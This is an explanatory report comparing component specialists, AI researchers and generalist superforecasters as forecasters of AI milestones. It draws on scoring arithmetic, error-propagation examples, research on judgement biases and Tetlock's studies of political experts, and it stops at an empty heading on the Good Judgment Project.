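# Do component specialists forecast whole-system AI milestones better than generalists?

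## Who counts as a specialist, and how forecasts are compared

AI forecasting means putting dates or probabilities on future developments in artificial intelligence. Forecasters estimate, for example, how a system will score on a test next year, when machines will be able to do every job, and how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Governments, investors and AI companies use such forecasts when they decide what to build and what to prepare for. Some forecasters have spent their careers on one component of AI, such as training chips or learning algorithms, or on the human brain, which some forecasters use as a benchmark for machines. Others know none of these subjects well but have a record of good forecasts about elections, wars and prices. It is an open question which background is more useful for forecasting AI as a whole.

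An outsider's view of when AI will reach a milestone depends on which forecasters they believe. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, reported when three groups expected an AI model to succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster (a forecaster with a proven record on other subjects) 2028, and the median member of the public 2037. Superforecasters have not always expected the fastest progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. *Shrinking AGI timelines*,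 by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reviewed five kinds of expert on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. It found different weaknesses in each and no forecast that seemed especially reliable.

### The groups

A component specialist is someone with deep knowledge of one input to AI progress. Examples include a chip engineer and a neuroscientist who estimates how much computation a brain performs. Studies seldom recruit such people as a separate group, which is the main difficulty in answering this report's question.

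AI researchers in general are a wider group, made up of people who publish at machine-learning conferences or work on AI in companies. Most have a speciality, but surveys usually group them together. Target-field experts know the work that AI may take over or change, but don't need to know how a language model works. For example, a virologist can judge which laboratory steps are hard for a beginner, and an economist knows how slowly firms adopt new tools.

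Generalist forecasters make predictions across many subjects and have no special training in the one being forecast. Superforecasters are the best of them. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), some earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Others earned it by forecasting very accurately on Good Judgment Open, a public website for geopolitical questions. Studies therefore choose superforecasters for their forecasting results but specialists for their publications and positions. A fair test would also select the 2% of chip engineers who forecast most accurately, a much harder group to assemble.

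Studies differ in whom they count as experts, so the term needs checking in each one. "Domain expert" usually means someone a study counts as expert in the broad subject of a question. The experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing panel that forecasts AI, include top-cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists from non-profit groups. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought experts and superforecasters together to debate threats to humanity. Its experts typically came from university departments, research laboratories or think tanks, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). We can learn only a little about component specialists from the median forecast of such a mixed group.

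A fifth group specialises in forecasting AI itself. The best-known example is the AI Futures Project, whose members combine estimates of the components into models of the whole and publicly score their own forecasts. So far, they have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit evaluator, reported that progress at the AI company Anthropic had about doubled in speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In even the most aggressive version of their own model, which was less than three months old, the probability of a speed-up that large by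 November was under 4%.

### What the forecast is about

Component questions are about one input, such as the price of a chip, the cost of the largest training run, or the computing power available in 2028. These inputs are the specialist's area of expertise. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the US research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) rate trends in computing power as a highly robust signal and specific predictions of AGI's arrival as a weak one. Their ratings reflect how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts a date. The limitation they list for computing power is that it is necessary but not sufficient for capability. A hardware specialist could therefore get every chip price right for ten years and still be far off on what the chips make possible.

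Benchmark questions ask how well AI will do on a fixed set of tasks. Examples include the eight-hour software question and a question on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, about the highest score any system will reach on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 before 2027. Such questions are easy to score because they have a date and a public result.

Whole-system milestones depend on many components at once. Surveys of AI researchers use two such milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour (FAOL) is the point at which every occupation could be fully automated. Although the two sound similar, Sarma and colleagues report median dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL from the same 2023 survey. The AI Futures Project uses other milestones, including a "superhuman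 AI researcher", which arrives when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its automated ones, and a "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than leading human experts at virtually all tasks. In the project's November 2026 update, all the forecasters expected the first of these in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and gave the second a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

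A question that sounds like a whole-system milestone can be a bundle of benchmark questions. For example, Metaculus asks when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear, but a single system qualifies by passing a short list of tests, including a form of the Turing test, the mathematics section of a US college-entrance exam and an old Atari game.

Experts can also seem to disagree when they are answering different questions. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when widely adopted products use it, and when it measurably affects society. Computer scientists usually forecast the first of these and economists the last. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

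### Scoring

A forecast can be scored only when its question has resolved, meaning that the outcome is known. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Take two invented forecasters and four invented questions:

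| Question | Outcome | A's forecast | A's squared gap | B's forecast | B's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip price falls by a third | 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| Training run costs over $10 billion | 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| New export ban on chips | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| AI passes a set exam | 1 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| Brier score | | | 0.075 | | 0.2025 |

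B was perfect on the three questions about inputs and policy. One confident miss on what AI could do was enough to make B's score almost three times as bad as A's. Someone who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25. (Some studies add up the gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure, so Brier scores from different studies may not be comparable.)

Calibration is a separate property. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. If three in ten events of some kind happen, a person who says 30% every time has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.21, but their forecasts don't distinguish the events that happen from those that don't. EconoTimes reported in *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* on a study of about one million resolved questions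 and contracts on four platforms. The study found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened across the 12 domains, but were biased in some highly consequential areas.

Researchers also compare people with simple rules. A "no-change" rule repeats today's value, and trend extrapolation projects the recent rate of change forward. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that neither individual specialists nor individual generalists beat either rule in the 2022 tournament, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. If neither group can beat these rules, it matters less which group did better. Extrapolation still requires someone to judge which trend to project and on what scale. Todd attributes some of his own forecasts of slow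 progress to doubt about whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He attributes others to misreading the scale, because on the kind of curve that benchmark scores were following, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

### One person against a crowd

Suppose five people forecast an event that then happens, and their probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. Their squared gaps are 0.01, 0.04, 0.16, 0.25 and 0.64, an average of 0.22. Now pool them. The mean forecast is 0.6, and its squared gap is 0.16. The improvement follows from an identity:

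squared gap of the mean forecast = average squared gap of the members − variance of their forecasts

The variance here is 0.06, so the mean forecast scores 0.22 minus 0.06, or 0.16. Whenever members disagree, their mean forecast scores better than the average of their individual scores. It doesn't always beat the best members, and two of the five did better on this question, but which members get lucky tends to change from one question to the next. Many studies use the median instead, which isn't guaranteed to beat the average score but usually does for the same reason.

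In this example, a specialist whose squared gap is 0.20 would be more accurate than the typical member of the group but less accurate than the group's pooled forecast. A headline that generalists beat the expert would be accurate, but it would mislead readers who took it to mean that the generalists knew more. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the difference of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants.

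Studies should compare individuals with individuals, or pools with pools. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives pooled Brier scores of 0.146 for superforecasters and 0.195 for regular forecasters, which suggests that selecting people for accuracy still helps after pooling. The label "superforecaster level" can obscure whether a benchmark is an individual or a pool. In recent research on AI forecasting programs, it means the combined prediction of several forecasters, as *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) explains.

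Comparing forecasters as teams can give different results from comparing the same people individually. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with AI programs on Metaculus. There was no statistically significant difference between the team of ten humans and a team of the ten best programs, but four of the humans individually ranked above every program.

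The evidence on whether larger pools forecast better is mixed. Metaculus data in *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* show that pools of the best 5 to 30 forecasters almost always did worse than the pool of everyone. Wilson found the reverse among AI programs. Against the professionals, a team of all 274 scored −12.08 points per question, while the top ten scored −0.26. Pooling also can't remove an error that everyone shares. If all five people in the example had said 0.2, the variance would be zero and the pooled forecast would be exactly as bad as each of theirs. In AI, nearly everyone has recently made the same error of expecting progress to be slower than it was. Surveys of researchers can also have shared errors, because small changes in wording can move a whole group's answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) treats this as a sign that even pooled answers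 may be a poor guide.

### The missing record

In their review, Sarma and colleagues write that AI researchers have expertise in the subject but not in forecasting, while superforecasters have the opposite profile. They say it is unclear which kind of expertise matters more for predicting AGI, and that "there is no empirical basis for weighting them". This wording deserves some caution because language models drafted most of the review's text. The human researchers who directed the drafting, revised the text and checked its facts and references say that the drafts sometimes overstated how confident a source was. The sentence also rests on a general book about forecasting from 2015, so it is best read as a judgement about a gap in the evidence.

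No one has yet built a system that meets the definition of HLMI, full automation of labour or top-expert-dominating AI, so no forecast of when one will arrive can be scored as right, though some old predictions have failed because their dates passed. The review cites an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from those that had already failed.

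All the evidence on who forecasts such milestones best is therefore indirect, and much of it comes from benchmark questions. Machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a forecasting experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which he and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, while superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most. This suggests that knowing the subject helps, but the experiment compared only one informed person with two crowds on a few benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues want many more such comparisons, on questions that resolve within six to 24 months, so that different kinds of forecaster build up a record. They also warn that someone who is well calibrated on next year's benchmark scores may be badly calibrated on when machines will reach human-level general intelligence.

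## Why knowing one part might help or mislead

A specialist's knowledge improves a forecast of AI as a whole more when more of the uncertainty comes from the part they know. If they used that knowledge perfectly, the improvement could be calculated with simple arithmetic, but psychologists have found several reasons why people don't.

### How error in one part passes to the whole

Effective compute is the computing power used to train an AI system, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Its growth has three sources: hardware that does more computation per dollar, higher spending, and algorithms that need less computation for the same result. The three multiply, so forecasters usually measure them in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which add:

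growth in effective compute = hardware growth + spending growth + algorithmic growth

Suppose someone forecasts all three for the next five years, and the standard deviations of their errors are 0.2 orders of magnitude for hardware, 0.6 for spending and 0.7 for algorithms. (These numbers are invented.) If the errors are independent, their squares add:

total error = √(0.2² + 0.6² + 0.7²) = √0.89 ≈ 0.94

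An error of 0.94 orders of magnitude is a factor of about nine. A hardware specialist who could predict chip progress perfectly would remove the 0.2 error from hardware, but the total error would only fall to 0.92, a 2% improvement. An algorithms specialist who halved the error in their own part would reduce the total to 0.72, a 23% improvement. The errors are squared when combined, so the largest ones dominate, and specialist knowledge helps most where outsiders are most uncertain. A hardware specialist has less to add because trends in computing power are fairly steady.

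A forecast of when AI will reach a milestone also depends on how much effective compute the milestone requires. Nobody knows this well. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 orders of magnitude, a factor of 100:

| What the forecaster knows | Error in growth | Error in growth and requirement combined |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 0.94 | 2.21 |
| Hardware growth exactly | 0.92 (2% lower) | 2.20 (0.4% lower) |
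| Algorithmic growth twice as well | 0.72 (23% lower) | 2.13 (4% lower) |

Both specialists lose most of their advantage. If effective compute grew by one order of magnitude a year, the combined error would move the milestone's date by about two years, and perfect knowledge of chips would reduce that error by a few days.

Specialists may also be biased. The expected squared error of a forecast is its variance plus the square of its bias, so bias can cancel the benefit of knowing more. The algorithms specialist removes 0.37 from the variance of the growth forecast by halving their error. If enthusiasm for the subject also leads them to overestimate growth by 0.61 orders of magnitude (a factor of four), the squared bias adds 0.37 back and they are no more accurate than before. For the hardware specialist, an overestimate of only about 60% would cancel the whole benefit of perfect knowledge.

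The calculation changes if the errors are correlated. An investment boom, for example, could increase both spending on chips and the number of researchers who improve algorithms. A correlation of 0.5 would raise the total error in growth from 0.94 to 1.14, but a specialist could then use knowledge of one part to estimate the other. Knowing algorithmic growth exactly would cut the total error by 51%, compared with 33% if the errors were independent, as long as the specialist drew the right conclusion about spending.

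### Required parts and alternative routes

Adding errors works for quantities such as effective compute. For events, it matters whether the parts are all required or can replace one another.

Specialists who consider only their own part will be too optimistic about an AI milestone that needs several parts, and too pessimistic about one that several routes could reach. Suppose a milestone needs three components, and each independently has an 80% chance of being ready in time. The chance that all three are ready is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, but a specialist who understands one and takes the others for granted will say 80%. Now suppose that three independent routes lead to the milestone, and each has a 30% chance of working. The milestone fails to arrive only if every route fails, so its probability is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. A specialist who sees only their own route will say 30%.

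A very large training run is close to the case where every part is required. It needs chips, electricity, a building and someone to pay, and spare chips don't help if there isn't enough electricity. Capabilities are often closer to the case where any one of several routes is enough. A developer who can't train a larger model may be able to find a better algorithm, improve the training data or let the existing model compute for longer on each question. High-level machine intelligence combines the two cases, because machines must be able to do every task but there may be several ways to achieve each one. If three abilities were required and each had three independent routes with a 30% chance of success, the chance of getting all three abilities would be about 28%. Someone who saw only one route to each ability would estimate about 3%.

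Specialists and outsiders can disagree about which case applies. A neuroscientist may believe that intelligence requires some feature of the brain, while an engineer may see copying that feature as one route among several. The engineer doesn't dispute the neuroscientist's knowledge of the brain, and more of that knowledge won't necessarily settle the disagreement.

Independence is again an assumption. If the three required parts tend to succeed together, the 51% rises towards 80%. If the three routes tend to fail together, the 66% falls towards 30%. If all three always succeed or fail together, the specialist who looks at only one part gives the right answer.

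### How expertise can distort a forecast

In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was working with a team in Israel on a school curriculum about judgement and decision-making. As Kahneman and Lovallo recount in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), everyone on the team wrote down how long the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one member, an expert in curriculum development, how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the rest had finished in less than seven years, and he thought this team was slightly below average. The team finished about eight years later.

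The team's first estimates came from an inside view, which builds a forecast from the plan and the details of the case. An outside view starts from how similar cases turned out. One story is weak evidence for either view, and Kahneman, in *Beware the 'inside view'*, called the outside view's accuracy in this case a fluke. The story also doesn't show that expertise was useless, because only the curriculum expert knew how earlier teams had done, although he didn't use that knowledge until someone asked. A generalist might have thought to ask about those teams but would have needed someone like him to answer.

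Component specialists are prone to the inside view because they can picture the next steps in detail. A specialist who pictures the plan for a new chip will probably expect the chip too early, while one who pictures a list of unsolved problems may expect it too late. Detail can also make a scenario seem more likely, even though adding a detail never raises its probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning*, found that both experts and lay people sometimes judged two events together to be more probable than one of them alone.

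Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed in *Support Theory* that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. "Unpacking" a description, by listing the specific possibilities it contains, makes the event seem more likely, while unpacking the alternatives makes it seem less likely.

Doctors are subject to this too. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them gave probabilities for two named diagnoses and for "none of the above". The other half gave probabilities for the same two diagnoses, three more that the first group's "none of the above" had included, and "none of the above". The total probability of everything except the first two diagnoses should have been the same in both groups,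 but it averaged 50% with the short list and 69% with the long one. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, averaged 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

In another of their experiments, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv each estimated the probability of only one of four outcomes for a man who had just had a heart attack. The outcomes ranged from dying in hospital to surviving for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, so the average estimates should have added up to about 100%, but they added up to 164%. When the same researchers gave medical students only two possibilities, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, the averages added up to 99%. The physicians' error therefore came from neglecting possibilities the question didn't list.

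A chip engineer estimating whether AI progress will stall can think of many ways chip production could go wrong, but may lump the possibility that better algorithms will make up for a chip shortage in with "everything else". Support theory predicts that the engineer will overestimate the chance of a stall. If the engineer lists ways progress could continue, the estimate should fall.

People can also fail to notice what a list leaves out. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a 1978 experiment in which students looked at a "fault tree", a diagram of why a car might not start. It had six main branches, such as battery and fuel problems, and a seventh for all other problems. The students divided 100 failures among the branches. Other students saw a tree with three of the main branches missing and should have moved those failures to "other". In one version, the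 share assigned to "other" should have risen from 7.8% to 46.8%, but it only doubled, and the students gave much more weight to the causes they could see. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years of experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches when the researchers repeated the experiment with them.

The mechanics' mistake resembles that of a specialist who overlooks other components, although the mechanics had at least worked on whole cars. It's less clear why people make this mistake. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: how easily the missing causes come to mind, ambiguity, and the credibility of the cover story. Specialists who draw their own diagrams should have the same problem if it comes from failing to think of missing causes, but should be less affected if it comes from trusting whoever drew the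 diagram.

Experts can be poorly calibrated even within their own speciality. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe a test in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment would have to be to make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

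Experts can also misjudge people who know less than they do. In a 1999 study, Pamela Hinds found that experts underestimated how long novices would take to do tasks on a phone. According to OpenSesame, a seller of online training, the experts did no better after recalling how long they had taken to learn, or after reading a list of common difficulties. Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006), in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, found that people valued extra information for predicting how uninformed people would perform, even when it reduced their earnings. These findings are most relevant to forecasts about people using AI, such as how much a chatbot would help a beginner in a laboratory. They are less relevant to forecasts of what AI can do by itself, because AI systems and human novices fail at different things.

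### When to trust an expert's intuition

Kahneman studied errors of judgement, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied skilled professionals such as firefighters. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment with regular patterns that help to predict what will happen, and enough practice and feedback for the expert to learn those patterns. Confidence isn't a reliable sign that either condition holds.

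Work on one component can meet both conditions. Chip engineers see many designs succeed or fail, and they soon learn from measurements which of their expectations were wrong. Nobody has had such practice with high-level machine intelligence, because it has never existed. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for skill that covers some of a professional's tasks but not others. One of their examples is a financial analyst who can judge whether a company will do well but not whether its shares are underpriced. A chip engineer asked about the future of AI may be in the same position.

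Kahneman and Klein describe long-term political forecasting as close to a "zero-validity" environment, where outcomes are effectively unpredictable, partly because Philip Tetlock found that experts did no better than newspaper readers. AI may be a low-validity environment instead, with weak but usable patterns, since computing power and many benchmark scores have followed fairly regular trends. Simple rules do well in such environments because they use weak evidence consistently, which helps to explain why trend extrapolation is hard to beat. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared professional judgement with mechanical prediction. Mechanical prediction did better in 63 studies and professionals in 8, with no difference in the other 65.

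According to Kahneman and Klein, weather forecasters and engineers typically resist requests for judgements outside their field. They work with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. Many component specialists may also resist such requests, in which case those who agree to forecast AI as a whole could be less cautious than their colleagues.

### Does splitting a question into parts help?

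A forecaster could try to avoid these problems by splitting a question into parts, estimating each one and combining the results. MacGregor and Armstrong tested this in *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994) with 280 volunteers and ten quantities whose true values were in reference books. Some volunteers estimated each quantity directly, and others estimated several parts that multiply to give it. The researchers measured error as a ratio, where 1 is a perfect answer and 10 means ten times too high or too low.

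Splitting the question into parts improved estimates for five of the six very large quantities. For the number of car accidents in the United States each year, the average error ratio fell from 93 to 1.9. But splitting made estimates worse for three of the four smaller quantities. For the yearly number of Argentine immigrants to the United States, the ratio rose from 4.9 to 47. Splitting slightly reduced overconfidence. People who estimated directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, and 11% were. Those who split the question expected 33%, and 9% were.

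MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that splitting an estimate into parts is useful when the quantity is extreme and very uncertain, and when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. The errors in the parts also shouldn't all be in the same direction. If the estimates of two parts are both 20% too high, their product is 44% too high.

By these criteria, splitting an estimate into parts should help when forecasting the computing power needed to train a model, a number with more than 20 digits. It's less clearly useful for a date such as 2040, which is uncertain but not extreme. It may also fail for the amount of computation that human-level intelligence requires, if the parts are as uncertain as the total. The volunteers had answered newspaper advertisements and had no special knowledge of the parts. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest consulting different experts for different parts, but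 they didn't test how well a team of component specialists would do.

Splitting an event into stages can also make it seem too unlikely. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential nominee. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which made the overall chance about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky identifies three common errors in such estimates.

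People often use each stage's probability as it looks today, when they should estimate it assuming that all the earlier stages have succeeded. After Trump had passed four of Silver's stages, the original numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave 74%. In the earlier example of three required parts, if success with the first raises the chance of the second to 90%, and success with both raises the chance of the third to 95%, the overall probability is 68% instead of 51%.

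The other two errors Yudkowsky describes are overlooking ways around a stage and giving moderate probabilities to stages that are nearly certain. The second compounds quickly. Ten stages that each have a 95% chance give an overall chance of about 60%, but someone who cautiously gives each stage 85% gets about 20%.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages is sound if each probability assumes the earlier stages succeeded. One reader replied to Yudkowsky that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters, used the method all the time. Another saw no particular evidence that the fallacy was common, and Yudkowsky supports his case with examples, not an experiment. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) applies the objection to estimates of the chance that AI takes over, and argues that multiplying stages gives systematically low answers.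 Unpacking an outcome into alternative routes has the opposite effect, since each route adds to the total. The way a forecaster splits a question can therefore push the answer up or down.

### What specialists may notice first

The best argument for specialists is that they may notice when a trend changes. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. Some of the signs they used weren't yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. An outsider who relied on the adult signs would have been wrong. Kahneman and Klein also consider recognising abnormal situations a mark of real expertise, and they warn that a formula works only until conditions change enough to make it obsolete.

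Chips have become faster at AI calculations partly because engineers represent numbers with fewer bits, moving from 32 to 16, then 8 and then 4. A hardware specialist knows that this source of progress must run out, while someone who extends the overall trend may not realise that it contributed. Specialists can also recognise a false obstacle. An outsider who hears that developers are running out of training text might expect progress to stop. Someone who works on training methods may know that models can also learn from generated problems whose answers a computer can check.

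This knowledge can greatly reduce a forecast's error. The forecast of effective compute had an error of 0.94. If there is also a one-in-five chance that algorithmic progress slows abruptly, leaving effective compute two orders of magnitude lower after five years than it would otherwise be, the error rises to 1.24. A specialist who could tell whether the slowdown was coming would bring it back to 0.94. That 24% improvement is about ten times the improvement from perfect knowledge of hardware in the original example. However, in most five-year periods the slowdown wouldn't happen, and a forecaster who extended the trend would look just as good.

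Noticing a change is also easier than working out its consequences. A hardware specialist may be right that one source of faster chips is running out, but have no special insight into whether spending or algorithms will make up for it.

### What each account predicts

If forecast accuracy depends mostly on how errors about each component combine, specialists should beat generalists on questions about their own component, and their advantage should shrink as questions involve more components. It should shrink less for algorithms specialists than for hardware specialists. Hardware specialists and well-informed generalists should be about equally accurate in forecasting the date of high-level machine intelligence.

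If the psychological distortions matter most, specialists should do worse than generalists on whole-system questions, and their errors should depend on what they work on. Forecasts from people who work on a bottleneck should be too late, and forecasts from people who work on a required part that is going well should be too early. Specialists should give ranges that are too narrow, and their answers should change when a researcher lists possibilities from outside their field. Asking them, before they forecast, how similar cases turned out should improve their accuracy.

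If specialist knowledge mainly helps people recognize change early, specialists should do about as well as trend extrapolation in steady periods and better when a trend breaks. Their lead over generalists should be brief, because generalists can read what specialists publish and update their forecasts. Comparing average scores over a year when trends hold would not reveal this advantage. Researchers would need to record forecasts often and check who changed their minds first and whether they were right to.

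## Specialists and generalists in forecasting studies outside AI

Most studies that compare specialists with generalists are about politics, where elections, coups and growth rates settle many questions within a few years. The best known is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Its results come close to supporting the claim that experts forecast no better than chance. The study could not test whether well-informed amateurs beat experts, although people often cite it for both claims.

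### Tetlock's political experts

Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work involved commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and collected their forecasts from the 1980s until 2003. These experts had 12 years of relevant experience on average, and just over half had doctorates, according to Beadle (2021), *Hvordan forbedre treffsikkerheten til prediksjoner av internasjonal politikk*, a review for Norway's defence research institute. Each expert made forecasts about four countries, two inside their expertise and two outside it. For each country they answered about 17 questions twice, once for a near date and once for a later one. Most questions looked 2, 5, 10 or 20 years ahead.

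Every question had three possible outcomes, and the expert divided 100% probability among them. For example, a governing party could gain support, lose it or stay about level. The total of 82,361 that reviewers often quote counts each of these probabilities separately, so the experts made about 27,500 forecasts.

Tetlock compared them with simple rules and statistical models. He also used a questionnaire to sort the experts by how they thought. "Hedgehogs" interpreted events through one big theory, such as the balance of power, while "foxes" drew on many ideas and doubted all of them. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* lists some of the accuracy scores, on a scale where the average expert scores zero and higher is better:

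| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | −0.01 |
| All experts | 0.00 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Cautious extrapolation of recent trends | 0.035 |
| Statistical time-series models | 0.07 |

The average expert forecast only slightly better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and trend extrapolation beat even the foxes. The best human forecasters could explain about 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 47% for the statistical models.

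On average, experts were no more accurate inside their speciality than outside it, but foxes forecast better in their own field and hedgehogs forecast worse in theirs. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that hedgehogs were especially weak on long-range questions in their own field. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock attributed this to hedgehogs using what they know selectively to justify more and more extreme predictions. Someone who knows less runs out of supporting arguments sooner.

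Hedgehogs also learned less from their mistakes. Tetlock calculated how much each expert should have changed their mind after an outcome, given the probabilities they had stated beforehand. After a wrong forecast, foxes made 59% of that change and hedgehogs 19%. After a correct one, foxes made 60% and hedgehogs 80%.

For AI, this suggests that a chip engineer who explains all progress by computing power would do worst on the long-range questions where their knowledge seems most relevant. But not every specialist is a hedgehog. Everyone in the study had a speciality, and it helped those who treated it as one source of evidence among several.

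Averaging hedgehogs' forecasts can also make them much more accurate. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, notes that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts. The hedgehogs had different ideologies, so their extreme errors tended to cancel out. Ten chip engineers with the same theory of AI progress wouldn't have this advantage, but a chip engineer, a neuroscientist and an algorithms researcher might.

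### What the study left out

The forecasters Tetlock called "dilettantes" were the same kind of professional as the specialists, and often the same people, answering questions about a region outside their speciality. An expert on Latin America, for example, might forecast events in China. The only amateurs were Berkeley undergraduates, and the experts easily beat them.

Tetlock's study included no amateurs with a proven record of good forecasting, so *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Misha_Yagudin, 2022), a review for the research consultancy Arb published under forum names, didn't count it as evidence about skilled generalists. Tetlock's comparison is closer to asking whether a neuroscientist forecasts chip progress as well as a chip engineer does.

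This also weakens a popular lesson from the study. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, argue that political forecasts stop improving once the forecaster knows about as much as an attentive reader of a good newspaper. The outsiders in the study were better educated than most newspaper readers and had spent years analysing other countries. The results show that the last stage of specialisation added little, but they don't show how much the earlier stages contributed.

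In a different objection, the economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2005) that Tetlock avoided questions experts would find too easy, and so left out subjects on which they agreed. Caplan concluded that experts are overconfident about disputed questions but may still be reliable about the core findings of their field. The economist Robin Hanson replied that this was a good hypothesis and that someone should test it. The same selection could affect AI studies. If a study includes only questions that chip engineers dispute, it will miss cases where they all know that something is physically impossible and a generalist doesn't.

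Collins adds that the experts probably answered many questions without much thought, because the survey was long and they had nothing at stake. That could explain why they forecast less accurately than models, but not why they did no better in their own field, where a quick answer should be better informed.

Tetlock also tested a common remedy for narrow thinking, which is to have people imagine several detailed scenarios before they forecast. When experts considered whether Quebec would leave Canada, their probabilities added up to 100% at first. After they split the question into scenarios, the total averaged 158%, and it reached 209% among foxes, who usually forecast best. Support theory predicts this increase. Even when they adjusted their answers to add up to 100% again, the foxes were no more accurate than hedgehogs.

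The distinction between foxes and hedgehogs has only partly held up. From 2017 to 2020, Norway's defence research institute (FFI) ran a forecasting tournament with 1,375 participants and 240 questions about security, politics, the economy and technology. FFI (2022) found that participants' scores on a general test of fox-like thinking didn't predict their accuracy. Their own accounts of how they had approached the questions did predict it, with hedgehog-like approaches linked to lower accuracy. A general test like this may therefore be a poor way to choose between AI specialists. Looking at how each one reached a particular forecast could be more useful.

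According to the Long Now Foundation (2007), Tetlock himself told an audience that regional experts, who had opposed the invasion of Iraq, had been the most accurate about how the war would go. At the time they were predicting that Iraq would be partitioned, which hasn't happened.

### The Good Judgment Project

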